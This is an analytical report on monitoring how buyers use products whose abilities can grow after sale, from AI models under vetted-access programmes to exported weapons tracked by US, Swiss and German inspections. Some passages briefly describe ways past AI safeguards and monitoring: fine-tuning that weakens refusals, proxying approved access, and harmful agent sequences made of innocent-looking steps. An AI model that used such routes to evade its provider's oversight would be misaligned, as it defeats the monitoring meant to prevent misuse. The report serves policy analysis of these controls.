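# Monitoring how buyers use capabilities that can be switched on after sale

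## Latent capabilities and what a check after sale can see

End-use monitoring means checking, after a sale or other transfer, that a product is still in the agreed place, with the agreed holder and in the agreed use. Governments do this for exported weapons and for dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses). AI companies do a version of it with their own customers. The work gets harder when a product can gain abilities after the sale. For example, the owner of a supercomputer can add processors a year after delivery, making it faster than the machine the exporting government approved. A hosted AI model can change without anyone touching the buyer's hardware. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells access to models that ordinarily refuse some cybersecurity requests, and under a programme called Daybreak it reduces those refusals for approved customers.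 After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak, and in OpenAI's coding app the user's own switch is off by default.

The faster computer and the less guarded model are both examples of latent capability. A latent capability is something a product can do after a change in settings, access, parts, training or tools, but does not or may not do at delivery. Unlocking a capability means making it usable, whether the seller, the buyer or a third party does so. Latent capabilities include both abilities that a maker built and then switched off and abilities that nobody has built yet but that a buyer can add.

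With AI models, it is hard to tell whether training after sale draws out an ability the model already had or adds a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling it elicitation if the training only makes a model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, and creation if it widens the range of behaviour the model can reach. A better score after training could come from either. The buyer ends up with the ability in both cases, but the distinction matters for testing before sale, because a thorough tester has some hope of drawing out an ability that is already there and much less hope of finding one that a buyer will later add with their own data. The problem is also growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques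 that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer.

### Some terms for AI models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers use it over a network. Every request passes through the host, which can in principle record it, refuse it or close the customer's account. Microsoft, for example, hosts Mistral Large, a model that Mistral developed (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs after processing.

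An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer has no central point from which to observe use after the download, and cannot retract the model. But Stein and colleagues point out that many people run such models on rented cloud servers, where a host, unlike the developer, still processes the data. Use becomes very hard to see when people run the model on their own hardware.

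Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can add abilities, and it can also weaken the model's refusals.

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. Anyone monitoring an agent therefore has to follow a sequence of actions, and a harmful sequence can consist of steps that look ordinary individually.

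Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account rules that keep a model from helping with certain tasks. A classifier is a program that scores text or actions for signs of prohibited use. A provider can use the score to block a request or send it to a human reviewer, but a high score doesn't prove misuse, because a hired security tester and a thief may type the same words.

### Four ways to unlock a capability

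The simplest way to unlock a capability after sale is for the seller to change the buyer's access. Daybreak does this through vetted access, the release of restricted abilities only to customers who pass a check. The seller has a record of who received the ability and can usually take it back. For example, OpenAI can withdraw an individual's Daybreak approval if the person turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key on the account. Of all the methods, this one gives the seller the clearest record of who has the capability, but that record doesn't show how customers use it.

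Buyers can also modify the product themselves. Export officials have long known this about machines and ask about it before the sale. Under *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, an exporter of electronic controllers for machine tools must describe whether the device could accept extra boards or software that would lift it above the controlled level. The exporter must also state whether the device has been downgraded and, if so, whether it can be upgraded later. For supercomputers going to certain countries, and for parts that upgrade one already installed there, the buyer must sign a security safeguard plan. Under BIS's older *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, officials and exporters were to consider the final configuration. An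 application to add 140,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of speed in those rules) to a system rated at 69,000 had to state 209,000.

That approach depends on the new parts coming through a licensing office. Fine-tuning a downloaded model needs no parts from the original seller, and the developer is not notified. The changes can also go beyond loosening refusals. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists fine-tuning for specialised languages or domains among the common uses of released models, along with changes to a model's structure to suit particular hardware. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) uses the category "capability extension" for training or redesign that gives a model a new subject area or a new kind of input and output.

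A buyer can gain a new capability by combining products without changing any of them. *Export Controls* (2000), by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives an example from computing. Exporters at the time needed a licence to send a computer faster than 28,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia and China, but people had already linked slower, uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Because the limit applied to each machine separately, a buyer could have built such a cluster without any single sale exceeding it. Buyers of AI models can similarly connect a model to a web browser, a code interpreter or a database, and Stein and colleagues warn that such combinations can expand what a system does in unpredictable ways.

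Finally, the product can pass to someone else. Diversion is the usual term for a product passing to a person, place or purpose that the seller or the licensing state did not approve. The product may not change at all, but the new holder has skills, equipment or intentions that the first buyer lacked, and has made no promise to the seller. A customer of a hosted model can pass on access to it by forwarding other people's requests. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or proxy their access, or to build it into products for outsiders. Forwarded requests would still arrive from an approved account, which makes them harder to detect than a missing physical product.

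Real cases can mix these routes. Someone can download a model, fine-tune it, attach tools and give the result to a friend, and each step moves the product further from what the developer tested.

### Where it is, who has it and what it is for

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the question of whether a buyer is keeping the agreement into three parts, and the division works for other products too. Location verification checks whether the item is in an authorised place. User verification checks whether the people or companies who have it, or have access to it, are legitimate. Use verification checks whether they are using it for a prohibited purpose.

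Each question needs its own evidence. For location, the classic method is post-shipment verification, in which someone visits a foreign buyer after delivery to check an exported item, typically by comparing serial numbers with the export papers. For the user, a seller can run a know-your-customer check, which covers who the customer is, who owns it, and whether its stated purpose is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald regard their enhanced version of this check as a screen before export and reject it for continuing monitoring. For use, they suggest comparing the declared purpose with the customer's known line of business, but they rate this method's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business fits the declared purpose.

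Suppose a university buys a supercomputer under an export licence for weather research. An inspector can visit and confirm that the machine is in the right building with the right serial number, and that the university is genuine and still owns it. But the inspector can't tell from these checks what the machine has computed, because the same processors can run a storm forecast or a simulation for a weapons programme. To find out, the inspector would need logs of the programs and somebody able to interpret them, and would have to trust that nobody had edited the logs.

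Remote access widens the gap. The older BIS guidance required applicants to declare whether people at other sites would log in, where those people were and how much they could do. Users who could run any program could trigger extra safeguard requirements, while users limited to specific business or financial software raised less concern. This distinction is sensible because restricting the software narrows the possible uses and leaves less to discover after the sale.

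Measuring how much a customer computes is more practical than learning why, and Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that a cloud company would use:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Running 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation gives a total of roughly 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could compare that total with a cap on how much computing one customer may buy, which is the purpose Avellar and Grunewald have in mind. The total would be the same for a drug-discovery project and a weapons project. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing, so a cap could miss them.

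The provider of a hosted AI model can often read the requests themselves, which are far better evidence of use than an inspector gets from seeing that a machine is running. But the provider may know much less than the inspector about who is making the requests, or for whom.

### Breaches, and what has to follow them

US arms law rests on the Arms Export Control Act and the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) sorts the violations a buyer can commit under these statutes into purpose, transfer and security violations. A purpose violation is using a weapon or service for something unauthorised. If the agreement has no terms on purpose, the buyer must keep to the purposes in the Arms Export Control Act, which include internal security and legitimate self-defence. A transfer violation is giving the item to an unauthorised party, and a security violation is failing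 to keep it safe.

Some of these breaches are easier than others to detect by counting stock. A missing item may indicate a transfer or a security failure, and a broken storeroom lock is easy to see. Using a weapon for a prohibited purpose can leave no trace in the store, because an army can return it the next day, clean and correctly labelled. OpenAI's terms for Daybreak set similar conditions in another field. Users may do only authorised defensive work, must not give outsiders access, and must secure their accounts properly.

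Seeing a breach is also only part of the work. Avellar and Grunewald are explicit that their methods detect violations and do not by themselves enforce compliance. For monitoring to restrain a buyer, five steps have to follow one another:

1. *A defined limit.* The buyer must have agreed to something specific enough to break. In dual-use exports this is often a licence condition, a limit on use, access or resale attached to permission to export. In American government-to-government arms sales the terms are generally in the transfer agreement.
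2. *An observation.* An inspector, a classifier, a journalist or a rival has to notice something, and the news has to reach whoever is responsible.
3. *A judgment.* Someone decides whether the event was a breach and how bad it was. Under the Arms Export Control Act a violation may be substantial because of the quantities involved or because of the gravity of its consequences.
4. *A response.* The seller or the state acts on the judgment: it demands a repair to the storeroom, say, or closes an account. US law also requires a report to Congress on receipt of information that a substantial violation may have occurred, or when an unauthorised transfer has taken place.
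5. *An effect on later sales.* The buyer's record changes what it can get next. In US law a finding of substantial violation, by the President or by Congress, makes the buyer ineligible for further transfers. That lasts until the President determines that the violation has ceased and has satisfactory assurances that it will not recur.

A weakness at one step limits what every later step can achieve. If officials noticed half of all breaches, judged half of those correctly and acted on half of what remained, seven breaches in eight would bring no response, and a buyer who knew this might reasonably take the chance. The Arms Export Control Act calls only for a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance" of compliance "to the extent practicable".

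The effect of the last two steps depends on what the seller still controls. A missile's seller cannot switch it off, so the seller's main remaining leverage is to refuse further orders or spare parts. The provider of a hosted model can end both current and future use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop current or future use of a copy that has already been downloaded. It can at most withhold the next release, which means withholding it from everyone.

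## American checks on exported weapons

American weapons go abroad through two channels. In a government-to-government transfer, a foreign government buys or receives them from the US government, usually through the Foreign Military Sales programme. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells to a foreign buyer under a licence from the State Department. Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act in 1996 to require end-use monitoring of both. The Pentagon set up the Golden Sentry programme for government-to-government transfers, and the State Department runs Blue Lantern for commercial sales.

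The US government transferred a record $117.9 billion in weapons, services and other security activities in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the commercial channel at $226.8 billion in fiscal 2025, 13% more than the year before.

### Golden Sentry

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon agency that administers foreign military sales, runs the Golden Sentry program, but military staff at US embassies do most of the checking. The rules are in the *End Use Monitoring* chapter of DSCA's manual and are based on the sale agreement. In that agreement, the buyer promises to use the items only for their intended purpose, to get written American consent before passing them on, to guard them about as well as the United States would, and to let American officials observe and review their use.

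Everything that goes through the programme gets at least routine monitoring. Embassy staff must record one observation each quarter of any American-supplied item or group of items in the country, and they usually do this while on other business. During a visit that GAO attended, officials saw some helicopters undergoing maintenance and later recorded on a form that they had found no potential violation. According to a textbook from DSCU, the Pentagon's university for security cooperation staff, they can also use credible reports from local media or embassy colleagues. These checks are light, but they sometimes reveal possible violations. One official noticed markings on vehicles which suggested that the buyer had given the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

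Sensitive items, such as Harpoon Block II missiles and certain night-vision devices, get enhanced monitoring. It normally runs like this:

1. Before delivery, one of the US military departments inspects and certifies the store where the buyer will keep the items. Night-vision devices and cryptographic equipment are exceptions.
2. The department sends the serial numbers to DSCA, which enters them in a database.
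3. Each year embassy staff visit the store, go through a security checklist for that type of weapon, and compare the serial number of every item with the database.
4. The buyer reports items that its forces have fired, lost or destroyed, and embassy staff update the database.
5. When the buyer wants to dispose of an item or transfer it, it asks the State Department for consent, and embassy staff verify any destruction.

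Some missiles are stored in sealed containers. One embassy official told GAO that he always checked the seals and, if one was broken, looked at the missile for signs of tampering. This is the annual check most relevant to latent capabilities, because it can show that somebody has opened a weapon. The inspector can tell whether they altered it only by examining the missile and recognising the change.

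DSCA also sends its own teams to review the work of the embassy and the buyer. It tells the embassy which items it wants to see about 90 days before a visit, and the embassy agrees with the buyer 15 days before the visit on which items the team will inspect at each site. This notice gives the buyer plenty of time to repair a fence or retrieve equipment lent to another unit. It is less help to a buyer who has sold a missile, because the buyer would still have to produce one with the right serial number. If intelligence or another source suggests a violation, DSCA's director can order a separate, faster check of particular items.

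### Blue Lantern

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls can check a commercial sale at three points through its Blue Lantern programme. Before granting a licence, it can ask whether the foreign company exists and placed the order, and whether the deal makes sense. It can ask again after granting the licence but before the goods leave. Only a check after shipment can establish that the goods arrived and that the buyer is keeping to the agreed use.

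Officials choose cases by reviewing licence applications one by one against a set of risk criteria. They also use a watch list of about 295,000 names. According to a summary of State's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials reviewed 173,514 matches between that list and the parties on applications in fiscal 2025. They opened checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. They also closed more than 350 cases, of which 27% were unfavourable. The main causes were these:

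| Cause of an unfavourable result | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Unable to confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| Unable to confirm that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The 2025 figures add up to 118, while 27% of 350 is about 95, so some cases evidently had more than one cause.

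Many of the causes in the table have nothing to do with how buyers use American weapons, so the 27% is not the share of buyers who misuse them. A company that doesn't answer letters may be a front for smugglers, or it may be badly run. In fiscal 2022, when 67 of 226 closed checks were unfavourable, the reasons included inconsistencies in the licence application, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. The total also combines checks made after a sale with checks made before it, when the buyer has nothing to misuse.

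The selection of cases matters even more. Suppose State handles 10,000 applications and 200 of them, or 2%, involve a dishonest buyer. Officials check the 400 that look most suspicious and catch 100 of the dishonest buyers. They report a rate of 25%, more than twelve times the true one, but miss half of the dishonest buyers. So a high unfavourable rate can mean officials are good at choosing whom to check, and a fall in the rate (it was above one-third in fiscal 2024) can mean buyers improved or officials chose worse. The regional rates are even less reliable. The rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of the checks State opened in 2025, or about 16.

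After an unfavourable result, State can deny the application or return it without action, remove a party from a licence, add a name to the watch list, or refer the case to its compliance office. Much of this is possible because State can act before the goods leave.

### Use for unauthorised purposes

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) reviewed American equipment in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had designed the Golden Sentry program to check whether recipients still had the equipment and protected it as required, not how they used it. The officials relied mainly on third-party reports to learn about misuse, but they had not considered looking into some third-party allegations that GAO found.

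The Washington Times (2022) quotes a written reply from Daniel Erickson, on behalf of the Pentagon, saying that its visits "do not include observation of the recipient's operational use of provided equipment", so American staff were unlikely to see any misuse. The law allows them to do more, because agreements made since late 1999 must reserve an American right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use.

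The main case in GAO's review concerned 220 Jeeps that the United States gave Guatemala between 2013 and 2018 for task forces that fought drug trafficking and patrolled the border. In August 2018 the Guatemalan government allegedly used seven of them to intimidate American and international organisations, and the Pentagon determined that in one case the target was US embassy staff. This misuse came to light because it happened in front of the embassy. An inventory would not have detected it, since all seven Jeeps would have been accounted for. The two departments reviewed at least five allegations about the Jeeps but at first recorded only one, which made it hard to see a pattern.

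Golden Sentry did not cover those Jeeps. According to the officials, the Pentagon supplied the Jeeps under a counter-narcotics law that did not require monitoring, although Guatemala had signed agreements that allowed it. Misuse can also escape monitoring when nobody can trace the weapon. *The Miami Herald* reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles on protesters, but the State Department never determined whether the rifles came from a US programme.

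GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how buyers use weapons, and make a plan to fix any deficiencies. The Pentagon agreed. As of December 2025, more than three years later, its officials said they were working with the State Department on a study. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### What happened to 158 incidents

GAO's September 2025 audit followed possible violations that somebody had noticed. DSCA's list of these had 158 incidents as of February 2025, most of which had reached the State Department from 2019 through 2024. Embassy staff detected many of them. Foreign governments reported 15 themselves, 12 came from news or social media, DSCA's visiting teams found four, and two came through intelligence channels. GAO found three more incidents that were missing from the list because people had reported them directly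 to State.

Reports of incidents can reach State late or not at all. Under the Pentagon's manual, embassy staff must report every potential violation immediately, but State had never explained which incidents it wanted to hear about, so staff used their own judgment. In four countries, staff said that if they found a storage site without the required lock, they might first work with the buyer to fix it. That seems sensible for a lock, but a Pentagon official also said that staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices, for fear of disrupting relations with the buyer's government. In another case, American offices spent more than a year gathering facts before DSCA told State.

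An office in the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs decides whether an incident was a violation. Of the 158 incidents, 105 were closed and 53 were open, including 23 that had reached State more than three years earlier. DSCA's list gave clear findings for only 32 of the closed cases. Officials told GAO that they look into every incident, but they could not readily say how many they had reviewed and searched old emails to answer the auditors' questions. One closed case involved an anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained. The list included the missile's serial number, but the official responsible said he had not investigated.

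One case about purpose led to a documented decision. DSCA had reported that a foreign partner might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State decided that there was no violation, because the sale agreement had not clearly defined limits on the aircraft's use, and it told the embassy to clarify the requirements. The purposes listed in the Arms Export Control Act help little in such a case, because "internal security" and "legitimate self-defence" cover much of what an armed force does. The same problem can arise with any product that gains abilities after sale, if the people who write the agreement consider only the uses it has when they sign.

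From January 2019 through February 2025, State reported three violations to Congress. One concerned poor storage. The other two were in one country, where a hostile armed group was operating American-supplied vehicles. State judged all three to be non-substantial, and took 30 weeks to decide and report on the last. The law calls for a prompt report when a substantial violation may have occurred, but officials said they typically waited until they had confirmed one. They had no records showing whether they had considered reporting most of the other incidents, and could not confirm that they had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers. The records are too incomplete to establish how many of the 158 incidents State should have reported to Congress.

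GAO examined 12 of the incidents in detail. While these were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners involved. The auditors chose the incidents to illustrate different types of violation, so the total can't be generalized to other buyers. The approvals were not in themselves illegal, because a buyer loses eligibility only after a finding of substantial violation, which a slow or abandoned investigation never produces. In one unfinished case, a buyer had possibly tampered with an American weapon in November 2023. Fifteen months later, the US government was considering providing that buyer with more weapons of a similar kind.

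The State Department sometimes acts on violations. After it confirmed one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, it wrote to a partner after confirming that the partner had moved American fighter jets to unapproved bases and operated them there. There is less evidence of action over misuse. US Senators Warren, Sanders and Lee quote a Pentagon reply stating that since 2012 State had not told the Pentagon to pause, reduce or cancel any government-to-government sale because of investigations into use for unauthorised purposes.

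### Israel and Ukraine

Wars make this monitoring harder. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (December 2025) assessed how well the Pentagon was tracking the sensitive items it had provided. According to Defense News (2025), the Pentagon had records for 44% of those items, down from 69% before the war in Gaza began. The auditors blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. They also found that DSCA and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had not overseen the items properly, the Dayton Daily News reports.

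An item without a record may be in Israel's store, unchecked, or soldiers may have fired it in combat without anyone updating the database, so a missing record is not evidence that Israel misused or lost anything. The auditors said they were concerned that adversaries in the region could acquire the items and study American technology. Complete records would have eased that concern, but the Pentagon would have learned very little from them about how Israel used its weapons in Gaza, which is what most public argument has been about. The published version doesn't identify the types of weapon involved, so outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps are. The 69% figure means that nearly a third of the sensitive items lacked records even before the war.

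In Ukraine, US staff had trouble reaching places where the army kept sensitive weapons, and many weapons were at the front. In 2022 DSCA changed its manual so that a buyer in a hostile environment can count its own stock and report the results. Under the current rules, American officials record the serial number of every sensitive item before it enters the war zone. The buyer then sends inventories, loss reports or data from approved barcode scanners, and the embassy records those items as "Observed by Partner Nation", which distinguishes them from items an American has seen.

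After Russia's invasion in February 2022, the State Department suspended routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine and consulted the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions. It resumed checks inside the country in fiscal 2023 with a limited number of site visits, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

Relying on a buyer to inspect itself is a weakness, and embassy staff told GAO that some partners are more willing or able than others to report their own problems. Ukraine had a strong reason to cooperate because it needed further deliveries. The Intercept (2025) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general first found shortfalls in tracking, and later found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded enhanced monitoring. So some of the gaps in wartime records were due to a shortage of money and staff. A larger staff would still check serial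 numbers and storage, not how the buyer uses the weapons.

### The officials' case for the programmes

Officials describe Golden Sentry mainly as a way to protect American technology and keep weapons out of the wrong hands, and it is useful for that purpose. A shoulder-fired missile is small, easy to hide and very attractive to terrorists, so the main danger is that somebody steals or sells it. Certified stores, seals and a yearly count are well suited to preventing this. These checks have also found problems. In one country, an embassy official counting night-vision devices found that some were missing.

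The checks probably also deter some diversion. An officer who knows that Americans will read every serial number next spring takes a considerable risk by selling a missile. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the sales it prevents. Deterrence should be much weaker for misuse in the field, since a commander who sends a vehicle to the wrong place has little reason to expect that an inspector will find out. It also depends on buyers believing that the United States will act on what it finds, and the 2025 audit gives them some reason to doubt that.

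The State Department says one aim of Blue Lantern is to build confidence and cooperation between defence trade partners. Catching a fake company before shipment also avoids a later investigation. State officials told GAO that the office investigating violations has several other responsibilities, which limit the time it can spend on investigations. The department accepted all six of GAO's 2025 recommendations, including to set time frames for investigations and document its findings, but GAO lists all six as open.

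### Changes in 2026

On 6 February 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14383, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026). It treats arms sales as a way to expand American weapons production. A section on eliminating inefficiencies gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to develop clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. The order also set up a group from the State, War and Commerce departments to coordinate their monitoring, and called for a plan to reduce the "onerous" process buyers go through to get permission to pass weapons on.

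The order presents the review of monitoring criteria as a way to ensure that partners comply and to reduce the risk of diversion. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), presents the same work as a way to cut delays and "cumbersome bureaucracy". The Arms Control Association's *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* observes that the coordinating group seems to be tasked with reducing diversion, not with assessing whether buyers use weapons to commit human rights abuses.

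The new criteria came out on 13 May in DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). When a military department considers recommending a weapon for enhanced monitoring, it must weigh three dangers:

- the loss of a critical American technical or intelligence advantage
- the compromise of built-in cryptography
- the diversion of a portable, easily hidden weapon to people who would use it for sabotage, insurrection or terrorism

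None of the three criteria concerns what the buyer itself does with the weapon. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must now sign each recommendation. DSCA describes the changes as strengthening the programme, and clearer criteria may well direct inspectors to the weapons that matter most. The extra signature makes it harder to add a weapon to the list. The departments must also review each year whether the listed weapons still belong there. The list is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has grown or shrunk.

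In February, the Pentagon completed a reorganisation that moved DSCA, which runs Golden Sentry, from its policy branch to its acquisition and sustainment branch (Saliman 2026, *DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment*). The under secretary in charge of that branch also sits on a new task force for promoting American military sales. DSCA already had a conflict of interest because its work included selling weapons as well as monitoring their use, and the move may make it worse.

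The Pentagon has acted on some of the auditors' older complaints. In June 2026 GAO closed two of its 2022 recommendations after the Pentagon adopted a procedure for allegations about equipment outside Golden Sentry, such as the Guatemalan Jeeps, and made its regional commands responsible for reviewing the monitoring data every quarter. In August, DSCA's *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026) announced a rewrite of the whole monitoring chapter. The rewrite clarified the wording to satisfy several audit recommendations but did not change policy. The rewritten chapter names the State Department office that investigates potential violations but sets no deadline for its investigations.

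## Weapons passed on after sale: Syria, Yemen and Islamic State

An exporting state that wants a weapon to stay with its buyer usually asks the buyer to sign an end-user undertaking (in Switzerland, a non-re-export declaration). The buyer promises to keep the weapons, or to ask before passing them on. For a long time, most exporters filed the paper and did little more. Switzerland was among the first countries to send inspectors, and it began only in 2012, after a newspaper photograph embarrassed it.

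### Swiss hand grenades in Syria

In 2003 and 2004 the Swiss arms maker RUAG supplied 225,162 hand grenades to the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which licenses Swiss arms exports, reports in *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria* that the UAE's forces signed a non-re-export declaration at director level.

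At the end of June 2012 a reporter travelling with rebels in Marea, north of Aleppo, photographed one of the grenades. A Swiss newspaper printed the picture, and on 4 July SECO froze all arms export permits for the UAE. The Local's *Swiss grenades found in Syria* (2012) reports that a spokeswoman conceded the evidence was unclear, but SECO took it seriously because a journalist had found crates of Swiss munitions in Libya the year before.

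SECO identified the grenade and traced it to the 2003 shipment, but the photograph was poor evidence of where the grenade was. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss lift arms export ban to Arab Emirates*, no pictures showed the site of the find, and SECO had no official confirmation of the location.

The Federal Department of Economic Affairs' *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* (2012) reports the findings of a joint Swiss-Emirati inquiry. In 2004 the UAE gave part of the shipment to Jordan to support it against terrorism, and from there the grenades "evidently" reached Syria. The gift was discovered only eight years later, and the last leg of the route is an inference. The UAE had some room to argue that a gift to an ally was not a re-export, because Swiss declarations have explicitly ruled out gifts and loans only since 2006.

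Switzerland lifted its export ban while the inquiry was still running. It resumed work on new licence applications on 21 September, eleven weeks after the freeze, once the UAE had assured the Swiss government in writing that it had re-exported nothing else. The measures Switzerland announced that day mostly concerned future sales. A high-level Emirati authority would have to sign each declaration, which would give Switzerland the right to inspect the weapons on site. SECO would also check some earlier exports to various countries.

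### American vehicles in Yemen

The UAE was also a buyer in the Yemen case, where it fought the Houthi movement from 2015 in a coalition led by Saudi Arabia. Both countries had bought American equipment on the usual terms, which require written American consent before any transfer. In February 2019 CNN reported from Yemen that they had passed American-made vehicles and weapons to militias. The leader of one militia was already under US sanctions for alleged links to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Amnesty International published a similar investigation the same week, based largely on footage of the fighting.

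CNN also obtained an image of the serial number on a mine-resistant vehicle that the Houthis held in the port of Hodeidah. The number matched the vehicle to a $2.5 billion sale to the UAE in 2014. This is good evidence of who first bought the vehicle, but not of how the Houthis got it, since they could have captured it from Emirati troops as easily as from a militia. Footage of friendly militias driving such vehicles is better evidence of a transfer. But an Emirati official told CNN that one of the main militias was part of the Yemeni forces and that the equipment remained in the coalition's collective possession. Whether lending a vehicle to an allied unit counts as a transfer depends on the wording of the agreement, as it did with the Emirati gift to Jordan.

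The Pentagon said it had not authorised any transfer to parties inside Yemen, and American officials began investigating. In May 2020, fifteen months after the broadcast, the State Department approved a possible sale of up to 4,569 used mine-resistant vehicles to the UAE for an estimated $556 million.

European exporters have also kept selling to the UAE. GKKE (2025), a joint body of Germany's Protestant and Catholic churches that reviews arms exports each year, describes Emirati support for armed groups as an established pattern, seen in Libya, Yemen and now Sudan. It cites reports that the UAE has supplied a Sudanese paramilitary force with armoured carriers that an Emirati company built and fitted with a French defensive system. In that case the French system left the UAE as part of another company's vehicle, which makes it harder for the original exporter to track. Germany licensed more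 than €146 million of arms exports to the UAE in 2024.

### European weapons with Islamic State

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that sends investigators to war zones, spent more than three years documenting Islamic State's arsenal. Its report *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) covers 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition that local forces had recovered in Iraq and Syria.

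The investigators photograph each item and its markings, ideally soon after its capture. Then they send the serial or lot number to the manufacturer, or to the government of the country where it was made, and ask who bought it. If the government answers, its sales records show the first buyer, and the export file should contain that buyer's undertaking. The investigators can then compare the undertaking with where the weapon turned up.

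Islamic State captured much of its arsenal on the battlefield, and the original buyer of a captured weapon may have kept its promise until it lost the weapon. But CAR also traced weapons that factories in the European Union had sold to the United States and Saudi Arabia. Those buyers had promised not to re-export the weapons without permission, but then supplied them to opposition groups in Syria, and some of the weapons went from those groups to Islamic State. In the quickest case, an anti-tank missile made in Bulgaria and sold to the United States reached Islamic State forces in Iraq within two months of leaving the factory.

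No exporting state is known to have penalised either buyer. Switzerland could freeze permits for the UAE with modest consequences for itself, but Bulgaria would find it much harder to do the same to the United States, its most powerful ally.

Tracing of this kind can easily fail. Investigators have to reach the weapon before it is moved or explodes, so in practice they need local forces to let them in. The marking must still be legible, and resellers sometimes grind off the serial number. Ammunition usually has only a lot number, which thousands of rounds can share. The seller must also have kept its records and be willing to share them. Even a full reply identifies only the first buyer. To trace later handovers, like the one from the UAE to Jordan, investigators need documents or an admission from someone who took part.

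### Swiss and German inspections

Since November 2012, Switzerland has been able to reserve the right to inspect exported arms when it licenses their export. By the end of 2024, its inspectors had made 65 visits in 40 states, according to SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025). Six of those visits took place in 2024, when SECO approved 1,914 export applications. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* gives the latest total as about 70 inspections in 42 countries.

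The Swiss federal audit office (EFK, 2018) reported that SECO picked destinations with a country risk matrix and that a visit could take six months to prepare. Inspectors aimed to see every weapon, but an internal handbook told them to insist on seeing at least 60%, and they did not always manage that. If a buyer with 100 rifles could choose which ones to present, it could sell 40 and still meet the minimum.

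The visits have still found serious gaps. In Lebanon, inspectors asked to see 10 assault rifles and 30 sub-machine guns exported in 2016, but saw only nine of the 40 weapons. Expatica's *Switzerland halts arms exports to Lebanon due to missing weapons* reports that they could not tell whether the Lebanese had passed on the other 31 or had refused access for some other reason. Switzerland stopped licensing arms exports to Lebanon because it judged the risk of diversion high. It didn't need to prove a diversion, since the buyer had promised to let inspectors see the weapons.

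In February 2025 Swiss inspectors in Jordan, which had received the Emirati grenades, could verify only slightly more than a third of the Swiss material there. Jordanian officials would not show them certain weapons, and there was "no trace" of others, according to the SECO report quoted in Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. SECO has said only that it will take the result into account when it considers Jordan's future requests. Indian officials showed another Swiss team weapons mainly by video, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video*. Video makes it harder to confirm where a rifle is, or that the same one isn't shown twice.

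Switzerland blacklisted a private Polish company after it passed Swiss ammunition on to Ukraine, Swissinfo reports. The case involved 645,000 rounds of sniper ammunition, and SECO now requires a written declaration from private recipients, according to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024).

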